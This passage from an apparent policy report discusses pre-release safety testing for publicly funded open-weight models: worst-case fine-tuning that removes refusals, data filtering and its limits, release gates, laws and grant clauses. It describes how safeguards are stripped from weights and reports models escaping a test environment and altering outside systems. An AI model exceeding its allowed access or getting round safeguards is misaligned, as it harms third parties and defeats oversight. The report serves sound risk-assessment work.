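Next, the evaluator acts as an attacker and fine-tunes copies of the model to make them as dangerous as possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as necessary for judging the worst case. The evaluator needs the weights themselves, not just access through a chat window. Fine-tuning a copy on harmless text is also worthwhile, because Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary training accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

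The evaluator gives the fine-tuned copies tools to search the web, run code and try again after a failure, because a model with these tools can do more than one that only answers questions. If the results are worrying, a trial with people, like the RAND study of biological attack plans, can show how much the model helps them.

Evaluators need to compare all these scores with those of models that anyone can already download, ideally after fine-tuning those models too. Tse and colleagues would scale the testing to the model's performance, with the heaviest testing for a model that exceeds the best closed models and a simpler evaluation for one far behind them.

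Finally, someone records the decision, the exact version tested, the results, any disagreement among the testers and the reasons for releasing or withholding the weights. The record should also include what would make the tests out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change in the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release.

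### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published an unusually thorough example of such fine-tuning tests in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker by applying OpenAI's best training methods to a near-final copy of the larger gpt-oss model. They reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0 per cent while keeping its general abilities. They also trained it further, aiming to make it as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

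The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", its threshold for serious risk. The biology copy scored one point above o3 on practical know-how and below it on the other internal tests. (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives a small deficit instead, probably for a different version.) Compared with three leading open-weight models, the copy scored about the same or slightly higher on most tests, and clearly higher on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

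Training on 264 practice challenges hardly improved the model's hacking. It did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless the testers gave hints. Many of the failures had little to do with hacking skill, as the model misjudged time limits, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon.

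Outsiders checked part of this work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, collaborated on four more tests. On average the worst-case copies did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, with a web browser. METR also gave feedback. But according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model stayed below "High".

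Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer mistake. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a patient attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. The hacking results also dated quickly, because within a year another open-weight model, Kimi K3, had completed an entire simulated attack.

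### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering out hazardous biosecurity text and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data the company had not cut in this way.

O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, filtered more aggressively and got a better result. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents by excluding any that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. A less strict version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier to keep the harmless ones. This two-stage filtering used less than 1 per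 cent as much computing as the training.

On the strictest form of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably fall. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

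But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, which comes to $68 at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour. Even if a model ten times larger cost ten times as much to attack, the bill would be under $1,000. The experiment therefore shows resistance to an attacker with a modest budget, but not how a filtered model would fare against the million-dollar attacker that OpenAI imagined. Collecting the right training text might be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but *Open Technical Problems* says that nobody knows how big an obstacle it is.

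Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A further safeguard added after training made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

For a general-purpose national model, filtering still looks worthwhile because it costs little and a downloader can't simply switch it off. Filtering would be harder for a model like Apertus, since the filter has to detect dangerous text in hundreds of languages. For a scientific model such as Genesis-Science-1, removing whole areas of biology could remove much of what the funder is paying for. Filtering out hacking material is difficult for a similar reason, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

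### The newest results on safeguards that resist removal

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result. Many different sets of weights can make a model give identical answers, but the speed of fine-tuning depends on which set it starts from. Rosati and colleagues suspected that the filtered models had resisted attack partly because of which set they happened to have.

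The researchers fine-tuned the strictly filtered and unfiltered models on hazardous biology questions for 293 steps. The table shows the average share of correct answers over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent rewritten form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
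| Unfiltered, equivalent rewritten form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

In its rewritten form, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one did. A different rewriting slowed the unfiltered model, which had seen all the dangerous text, until it looked more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a released model with no information about a dangerous subject isn't guaranteed to be slow to learn it. They constructed an artificial example that recovered the missing ability in a single step.

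They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to tampering. Their figures don't fully support that, because the rewritten filtered model still scored 6 points lower on new questions than the original unfiltered one. With only three runs, this difference could be noise or a real benefit. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. But the finding means a funder shouldn't accept a developer's claim of resistance based on one attack on one form of the weights.

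Safeguards added after training have a poor record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge last only several hundred training steps when outside teams attack them. *TamperBench* tested current defences of this type against nine kinds of tampering, and they largely failed. Tse and colleagues describe a newer method that trains selected abilities into separate parts of the model and leaves those parts out of the release, but researchers have shown this only in small models. For now, a funder should assume that a determined attacker can remove any safeguard in published weights.

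### What remains unmeasured

*Open Technical Problems* sets out 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer, several of which limit what a release test can show. Researchers don't know which kinds of tampering give the best estimate of the worst case, or which they can skip. Most studies rely on fine-tuning, but people can also merge a model with another, compress it or edit its internal signals. No existing set of tests covers all of these methods. As of March 2026, the paper found only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. Thinking Machines has since reported similar tests of its Inkling models.

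Testers also assume different attackers, often without saying so. The Apertus team assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, while OpenAI assumed an expert with a large budget. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes that testers describe the attacker in advance under six headings: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would prevent a developer from choosing a weaker attacker after seeing the results, which is why medical researchers also write down their plan before a clinical trial. It wouldn't settle which attackers a government should worry about.

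The taxonomy also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A failed attack may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

Even an excellent test goes out of date, because a model's ability depends partly on the tools people use with it. Someone may later write better software for planning a task, checking the work or dividing it among several copies of the model. *Open Technical Problems* cites research in which a little fine-tuning and repeated reasoning raised models well above their advertised abilities. In the gpt-oss tests, clumsy time management and tool use held the model back at hacking, and better software might well have fixed some of this. Testers can't use tools that don't exist yet, but they can use the best ones available and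 leave a margin for improvement.

### The objection that testing is pointless

People can remove safeguards even from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training an imitation, and MacCarthy rightly argues that this is no reason to leave them out. This only partly answers those who say that testing an open-weight model is pointless because attackers will use a version without the safeguards. Removing safeguards from downloaded weights is much easier than removing them from a closed model, and it leaves no trace with the developer.

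The objection that refusals won't last applies only to tests of the safeguards. If they won't last, the funder needs to know what the model can do without them, which tests on fine-tuned copies measure. A model that is useless for making weapons after a million dollars of hostile training is reasonably safe to publish even if its refusals are weak. MacCarthy mentions a researcher who asked a model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and received an answer, but this alone shows only that the model complied.

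Safeguards are still worth testing because many people never remove them. A model can also cause harm without an attacker. According to researchers whom MacCarthy cites, Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, and a buyer running a model inside a hospital would want to know about that.

The objection holds when the funder has already promised to publish the weights regardless of the test results. Testing can then help defenders prepare, but it can't prevent the release.

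### A release gate for an imagined national model

Suppose a government pays for a general-purpose language model with 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main training run for their model of that size at about 6 million processor-hours, which would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour. The pass marks and most of the prices below are illustrative, and a real funder would need specialists to set them.

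| Step | Pass mark | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data record and hazard filter | Filter catches 95% of dangerous documents that auditors plant, in each main language | $160,000 |
| Automated tests of the base and finished models | Finished model complies with under 5% of plain harmful requests in each main language | $20,000 |
| Fine-tuned copies with tools, plus two rival models treated the same way | Under 45% on a biology test where experts score 55%; no completed attack on a simulated network; no more than 5 points above the better rival | $300,000 |
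| Expert testing, 24 person-months | No weapon instructions that experts judge both workable and hard to find elsewhere | $480,000 |
| Independent review | Reviewers confirm that the testers had full access and followed the plan | $100,000 |

The total is $1.06 million, or about 9 per cent of the cost of training. The filtering estimate is based on *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors. Apertus used about 27 times as much text, which would take nearly 80,000 processor-hours to filter at the same rate. Filtering text in many languages could cost more.

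If the fine-tuned copy came within 5 points of the biology limit, or the experts disagreed, the funder would pay for a second round. It might spend $1 million on more determined fine-tuning and $400,000 on a trial with people, bringing the total to about 20 per cent of the training cost. Starting with the cheaper tests fits the approach of Mougán and colleagues, who want evaluators to use the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. A light first round could miss something that a heavier one would find, so the threshold for starting the second round should be cautious.

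A score also has a margin of error, and the pass mark should apply to the top of the range it gives. Suppose the fine-tuned model gets 40 per cent on the biology test. With 600 questions, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 600), or about 4 points, so the true score could be as high as 44 and the model passes. With 52 questions, the number in OpenAI's troubleshooting test, the margin is about 13 points, so the true score could be as high as 53 and the model fails. This rule gives the developer a reason to pay for a large enough test.

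The limit is 10 points below the experts' score, which leaves room for better tools to raise the model's score after release. If they raised it by one point a month, a model that only just passed would reach expert level in about ten months. Nobody knows the real rate, so the funder should repeat the test every few months after release and use the results to set a stricter limit for the next version.

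Three people would have to sign before release. The developer's head of safety would sign the test results, and the lead outside tester would confirm that the tests were adequate. A senior official at the funder, with no role in building or promoting the model, would approve publication. If any of them refused, the weights would not be released. The funder and developer would set the pass marks before training and publish the main results a month before releasing the weights.

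The remedy for a failed test depends on the step. If the finished model answers too many plain harmful requests, the developer can train it to refuse more and test it again within weeks. A dangerous score on the fine-tuned copy is much harder to fix, because the ability is in the weights. The developer might have to filter the data more strictly and pay for another $12 million training run, or settle for hosted access.

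### How the Apertus tests compare

The first version of Apertus would have failed an early step of this gate. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter model complied with 10.3 per cent of the plain harmful requests in HarmBench and 36.2 per cent of the jailbreaks. For the smaller model, the figures were 16.2 and 39.0 per cent. They chose not to work on resisting jailbreaks because anyone could retrain the model and whoever runs it would have to add filters anyway.

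That is a sensible reason to put less effort into refusals, but it makes testing models without them more important. The first version's manual tests used the released models with their refusals in place. Testers tried requests about weapons, medical disinformation, private individuals and propaganda in less common languages, and found nothing they thought would have justified a delay. A separate safety benchmark covered 12 languages, a tiny fraction of the number in the training data. The team filtered its data to remove toxic text, personal information and websites that had opted out, but not to remove weapons science.

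Version 1.5 came much closer to passing the imagined gate. The smaller model's result on plain requests would meet the 5 per cent mark, and the team also tested copies without refusals. It would still fail, because nobody tested it on making biological weapons. Tests on copies without refusals also don't show what further training in a dangerous subject could add. For a model as limited as Apertus 1.5, the light first round would probably settle both points, at a small fraction of what the Swiss public has already spent on computing.

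### Who runs the tests

Requiring a model to pass tests before release works only if the testers are free to report a failure. A company that the developer hires may worry about losing the next contract, so the funder should choose and pay the testers itself. This doesn't help if the funder also wants the model to pass. A government testing centre is another option, but its independence can weaken, as recent events in the United States show.

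The American centre, CAISI, published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing such reports. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information.

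*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News on 8 November, cited two unnamed former officials who said the White House arrangement was already under way. Officials at the centre, formally an independent part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. The centre had no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

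Critics fear that officials could now alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders can't check unless the centre publishes its findings. The problem would be worse with a publicly funded model. If the centre tested Genesis-Science-1, both it and the Department of Energy would answer to a White House that wants its national AI programme to succeed.

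A funder can't make a testing body completely independent, but it can reduce the pressure on the testers. It could guarantee the budget for several years, let the testers choose their own methods, and give them the right to publish their main findings by a fixed date without anyone's approval. It could also ask another country's institute to repeat the most important tests. A British team, for example, would have little reason to protect a Swiss model. Governments may be unwilling to share classified knowledge about weapons, so a domestic laboratory might have to run the tests that require it while the foreign team handled the rest.

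## What laws and grant conditions already require

A funder that wants a release gate like this one would have to write most of it into its own agreement. The European Union comes closest to requiring safety tests by law, but only for very large models. American testing is voluntary, and China's new proposals concern exports. Biology is a better example of how to attach safety conditions to public money.

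### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It covers anyone who offers one in the EU, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge, so the Swiss universities behind Apertus have to comply. The Act holds the "provider" responsible, and its definition of the term includes a public authority that has a model developed and releases it under its own name. A ministry that puts its brand on a contractor's model could therefore take on the legal duties itself.

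A provider has four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, with information about its design and use, are exempt from the first two. None of the four duties requires testing the model for dangerous abilities.

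Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The open-source exemption does not cover these models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments it proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, focused on delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI and did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the open-source exemption.

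A good estimate of the number of operations used to train a model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and working out the correction takes about four more. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations, which is 63 per cent of the threshold. The last two rows of the table are invented examples.

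| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, smaller | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ | No |
| Apertus, first version, larger | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Apertus 1.5, larger | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Trillion-parameter model that uses a twentieth of its parameters at a time | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
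| 400-billion-parameter model that uses all of them | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The true totals for Apertus are somewhat higher, because the Act also counts computing used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. The larger model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, so another round or two of training could make it subject to the heavier duties.

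The EU may soon have to apply these duties to a model it paid for and promised to publish. Its supercomputing competition requires a model with at least 400 billion parameters and open weights. If the winning model used all its parameters for every token, it would reach the threshold at which EU law presumes a model to be risky after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of what Apertus used.

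Many large models use only a small part of their network for each token, as in the fourth row. Such a model can be far more capable than Apertus and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can still designate it as risky, but only if it knows about the model.

Models developed and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. Genesis-Science-1 might qualify while it stays inside laboratories, but that would be much harder to argue once anyone could download it for any purpose.

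Even if a model is above the Act's threshold, its provider doesn't need permission to publish it. The provider assesses the risks itself, and the Act sets no score that a model must stay below. A European funder would therefore have to add tests for smaller models, plus fixed pass marks and a release decision for models of every size.

### The unpublished American framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on voluntary government testing of the most advanced models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise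 a mandatory licence for publishing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the arrangement as stopping short of formal licensing.

The threshold depends on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that gave expert advice on growing a virus but was poor at breaking into computers. This is a serious gap for a publicly funded science model. The order also doesn't say that a bad result stops a release.

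Officials put the details in a separate framework, which they showed to selected companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defined a covered model as closed-source, which exempts open models, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Three unnamed people described the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. One source told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which Chinese laboratories don't care about.

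MacCarthy uses Meta's Muse Spark models to show how odd the exemption is. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt it from the review under the August framework.

The administration was already reconsidering by 5 August, when Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they might add open-weight models. On 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a *Wired* report that the government was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

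The inclusion of frontier-level open models is so far a reported plan that no published text confirms, and nobody outside the process can tell whether it is in force. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that this remained so and that it was unclear which models the framework covers. A university can't prepare for the test because it hasn't seen the criteria. Developers of open models know less than their larger competitors because officials largely left them out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

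Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and MacCarthy considers it voluntary in name only, since the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. Whether testing is voluntary matters less for a public project, because the Department of Energy could agree with Arcee AI that Genesis-Science-1 will go through government testing, whatever the framework says about open models. The department would still have to arrange the biology tests separately.

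California's 2025 law on frontier models doesn't cover the first Apertus either. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, about 16 times the estimate for that model.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The list includes core language-model technologies, AI that finds software vulnerabilities, and AI that writes and alters malicious code, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that could threaten critical infrastructure, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports.

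Under the draft, a Chinese company could go on selling access to a model through an app or a programming interface, but the government could restrict installing the model on servers abroad. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, which would protect people who use existing Chinese weights.

The rules are less clear for a new model, because its weights are not yet public when the developer decides whether to release them. Yicai Global reports that exports of open-source AI technology could qualify for easier treatment, including automatic licensing. This suggests that a first release containing restricted technology might need a licence, though perhaps one the ministry grants routinely. An automatic licence would give the government a record of the release but would not require it to test the model. A strict reading of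 the rules could block the release of a model with strong hacking skills, such as a successor to GLM-5.3.

These rules are still a draft. Public consultation ran until 15 November, and final rules are to follow. Under the one part that already applies, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, including transfers that had begun but were not complete.

The outcome also matters to funders elsewhere. Most estimates of marginal risk compare a new model with the best Chinese weights. If China stopped publishing its strongest models, a publicly funded Western model could find itself near the top of what anyone can download, and the argument that withholding it would achieve nothing would lose much of its force. (US export law generally leaves published technology alone.)

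### How biology funders attach safety conditions

A funder can make a safety policy a condition of an award, so an institution that takes the money also accepts the policy. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, requires applicants to assess the ethics of their own projects and can send sensitive projects for a security review before signing the grant. US rules on dangerous biological research are the most developed example of this approach.

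The oldest of these rules cover research on altered DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires any institution that receives its support for such research to have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members. The rules then apply to all research of this kind at the institution, including projects a company pays for. If a project breaks them, NIH can suspend or end funding for that project and for the institution's other work in the field.

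The government added further rules after it intervened too late in a case involving bird flu. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. By the time a federal advisory board reviewed the results, both teams had finished the experiments and submitted their papers. The board first recommended leaving the methods out of the papers. It reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and journals published both papers in full. The government also adopted a policy that March for identifying such research earlier.

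Under a fuller version from May 2024, the scientist checks the proposal against lists of pathogens and worrying experimental outcomes. A university committee reviews that judgment and helps write a plan for reducing the risk, which the funding agency must approve before the work begins. Research that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous also goes through a review at the government department level. The scientist must keep checking during the project, because an experiment can turn out more dangerous than expected.

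This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace it within 120 days and paused funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The office missed the deadline and had not published a replacement by the end of 2025. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how a review can work than to what American biologists must do today.

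Under the 2025 order, an institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. Each award must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This exposes institutions to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who obtained money dishonestly. These claims do not compensate people harmed by the research.

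### Where the comparison with model weights fails

The ferret papers and model weights pose much the same problem. In both cases, a public funder paid for something useful that other people could misuse once it was public and that nobody could take back. Reviewing the work at the proposal stage and again before publication makes sense for both, as does a duty to report unexpected results.

A biology reviewer can learn a lot from a proposal because it names the pathogen and the experiment. A proposal to train a language model reveals much less about the result, so the review before release is more important for models than for biology. Published weights are also easier to use than a published method. A reader of the ferret papers would still need a laboratory and years of training to use the method, while someone who downloads a model can run it the same day.

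The threat of losing future grants works well on universities because most of their biologists depend on public money. It would work on ETH Zurich and EPFL for a similar reason, but less well on Arcee AI, which has private investors and commercial customers.

American funders also face a constitutional limit, since courts may treat publishing weights as speech. The Supreme Court has let the government define what its own programmes pay for, but in 2013 it struck down a grant condition that controlled what recipients said outside the funded programme. Courts would probably uphold a condition on a funded model, but one that covered every model a university published, as the NIH rules cover every altered-DNA project, would be much easier to challenge.

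### Clauses for a model grant

An agreement could use staged review, as in biology, and apply most of its requirements before publication. The time limits and percentages in this outline are illustrative.

1. Scope. The agreement covers every model that the developer trains with the funder's money, computing time, data or staff, and every later version built on one. Project partners who train a model from the funded research accept the same terms.
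2. Custody. Until the funder approves a release, the weights stay on systems named in the agreement. The developer secures them against theft and logs every copy.
3. Test plan. Before training starts, both sides sign a plan that names the tests, the attackers they simulate and the pass marks. The funder publishes any later change with its reasons.
4. Access. Testers chosen by the funder receive the weights and enough computing time to fine-tune them. They may publish their main findings without either side's consent.
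5. Surprises. If the developer finds a dangerous ability that the plan doesn't cover, it tells the funder within five working days and does not release the model until testers have examined it.
6. Decision. The developer publishes weights only with the funder's written approval. The funder answers within 60 days of receiving complete results. If it doesn't, the decision passes to a panel named in the agreement, and the weights stay private until the panel has decided.
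7. Failure. A model that fails may go back for correction and retesting, or the parties may agree on hosted access. The agreement states in advance who pays for each.
8. After release. The developer keeps an archived copy of each version, reports serious incidents and passes on corrections for an agreed period.
9. Breach. The funder keeps the last 15 per cent of the grant until the developer has completed the tests and complied with the decision. A developer that publishes without approval also repays part of the grant and can't apply again for five years. A separate clause allocates compensation for harm to others.

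The custody clause probably matters most, because any penalty for an early release comes after people have copied the weights. The clause is easy to write for a model trained on a public supercomputer. CSCS could have required the Apertus weights to stay on its machine until the tests were finished. But CSCS also helped build Apertus, and a contract with itself would be of little use. The ETH Board, which funds the universities, would be a better party to the agreement and should hold the right to approve the release.

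The Department of Energy would need to agree with Arcee AI on terms for the custody, testing and release of Genesis-Science-1 before handing over its data and its experts' time. If it has already shared them without such terms, it can only ask Arcee AI to accept them voluntarily, perhaps in exchange for help with the next model.

Clause 6 protects the developer as well as the public. Without a deadline, a nervous official could block a safe model indefinitely by never answering. Automatic approval after 60 days would prevent that, but it would reward a developer for submitting confusing results and waiting. Passing the decision to a panel avoids both problems, provided the panel's members are appointed before anyone knows the model's scores.

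For the imagined national model, with its $12 million training run, a penalty of 15 per cent of a grant that size would be $1.8 million. That is more than the $1.06 million that the first round of tests would cost, so a developer couldn't save money by skipping them. The penalty might not deter a company that expected to earn far more from an early release. Demanding the whole grant back would be a stronger threat in principle, but it could bankrupt a small laboratory, and a government that had just celebrated its national model would be reluctant to do that. Withholding a final payment is easier because the funder doesn't have to recover money that the developer has already spent.

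## What a funder can observe after release

A grant agreement can require a developer to report serious incidents, but the developer can only report those it learns about. After release, it can count downloads from the main hosts, look for published derivative models, and read incident reports and research papers. Companies that run the model for others can share figures on its use, but nobody else sees what users do with it on their own machines.

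A funder can learn from monitoring whether the next version needs stricter tests, and hospitals and companies can learn early that they need to protect themselves.

### What a download count means

Download counts are the easiest figure to get and also the easiest to misread. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request to its file server as a download. A hospital that fetches a model once and runs it for 5,000 staff adds one download, while a program that fetches the same model every night to test other software adds 365 a year without anyone prompting the model.

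In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records for 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day. Automatic software still inflated the figures for old models, so some of their analysis excludes downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. This cutoff makes sense in a study of popularity, but a funder watching for harm has to keep counting after the first year, because people were still using Stable Diffusion 1.5 for explicit images long after newer versions came out.

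Many people also get their copy of a model from someone other than the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage models for other software accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Other users get models through Ollama, a program for running models at home that has its own model library. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers 1,643 applications that use models without safeguards. Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43 per cent of them, and a direct download from Hugging Face in only 14 per cent.

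The four million downloads reported for Apertus are therefore a poor measure of how many people use it. The total also combines versions with very different download counts. The page where Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the first 70-billion-parameter base model showed 528 downloads in a month.

### Registration before download

The registration form for Apertus 1.5 collects an email address and username, but not a real name, employer or purpose. *Apertus v1.5*, an assessment by the Dublin research group AIAL, confirms that the larger version has the same requirement. The page for the first 70-billion-parameter base model shows no registration form.

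The resulting list is most useful for sending warnings. The Swiss AI Initiative advises users to download new weights every six months, and an email is more likely to reach them than a notice on a web page. But the list becomes incomplete as soon as somebody republishes the model, which the Apache licence allows. One user has reposted the smaller first version as *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*, without what the page calls the "privacy-violating gating mechanism". A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum noted that people who receive such a copy have to follow the licence but not the use policy that the first downloader accepted.

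Few popular models have this kind of registration. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues examined most closely, models that required users to accept conditions accounted for about 3.6 per cent of downloads in 2025, and models that also collected users' information accounted for 1.2 per cent.

Registration mainly harms the privacy of honest users. A criminal can give a throwaway address or take a reposted copy, while a journalist under a hostile government has to leave a record that a court could demand or a hacker could steal. Opponents of registration add that open release is meant to let people use a tool without asking permission or being watched, so a list of users defeats its purpose. Registration can also hinder transparency. AIAL found that the official summary of Apertus's training data was behind the same form on Hugging Face, although the project had also posted it openly elsewhere.

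The privacy objection is strong against any attempt to track what people do with a model, but weaker against requiring an email address, which reveals only that someone took a copy. Still, requiring an address adds little safety, and a funder could get much of that benefit from a voluntary mailing list. The least careful users wouldn't sign up, but many of them would ignore a warning anyway. Compulsory registration is easier to defend for a model that only just passed its release tests, provided the developer deletes the addresses when it stops supporting the model. Counting published derivatives raises much less of a privacy problem, since their creators chose to make them public.

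### Tracing derivative models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 known derivatives over several generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, so a funder that counted only those would have missed 88 per cent of the derivatives. They also found that licences often become more permissive from parent to derivative, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Descriptions tend to get shorter, so a safety warning on the original model's page may not reach someone who downloads a later generation.

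These trees depend on what people choose to declare. Hugging Face has a field for the parent model, but filling it in is optional and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier study in which more than 60 per cent of models named no parent. The written descriptions fill some of the gap. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested 2,055 cases without using the parent field and found the correct parent's name in the description in 54.3 per cent of them.

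Even when a model's parent is known, the records often don't show how the model was changed. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that 52.7 per cent of the language models it studied had no label for how their makers had derived them. A harmless compressed copy and a version retrained for hacking can therefore look the same in the records.

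The weights are better evidence of a model's parentage, because ordinary fine-tuning changes most of them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares small blocks of weights from the same positions in two models and scores how well they match. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads at most 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file and takes about two minutes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a compressed copy of the French model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

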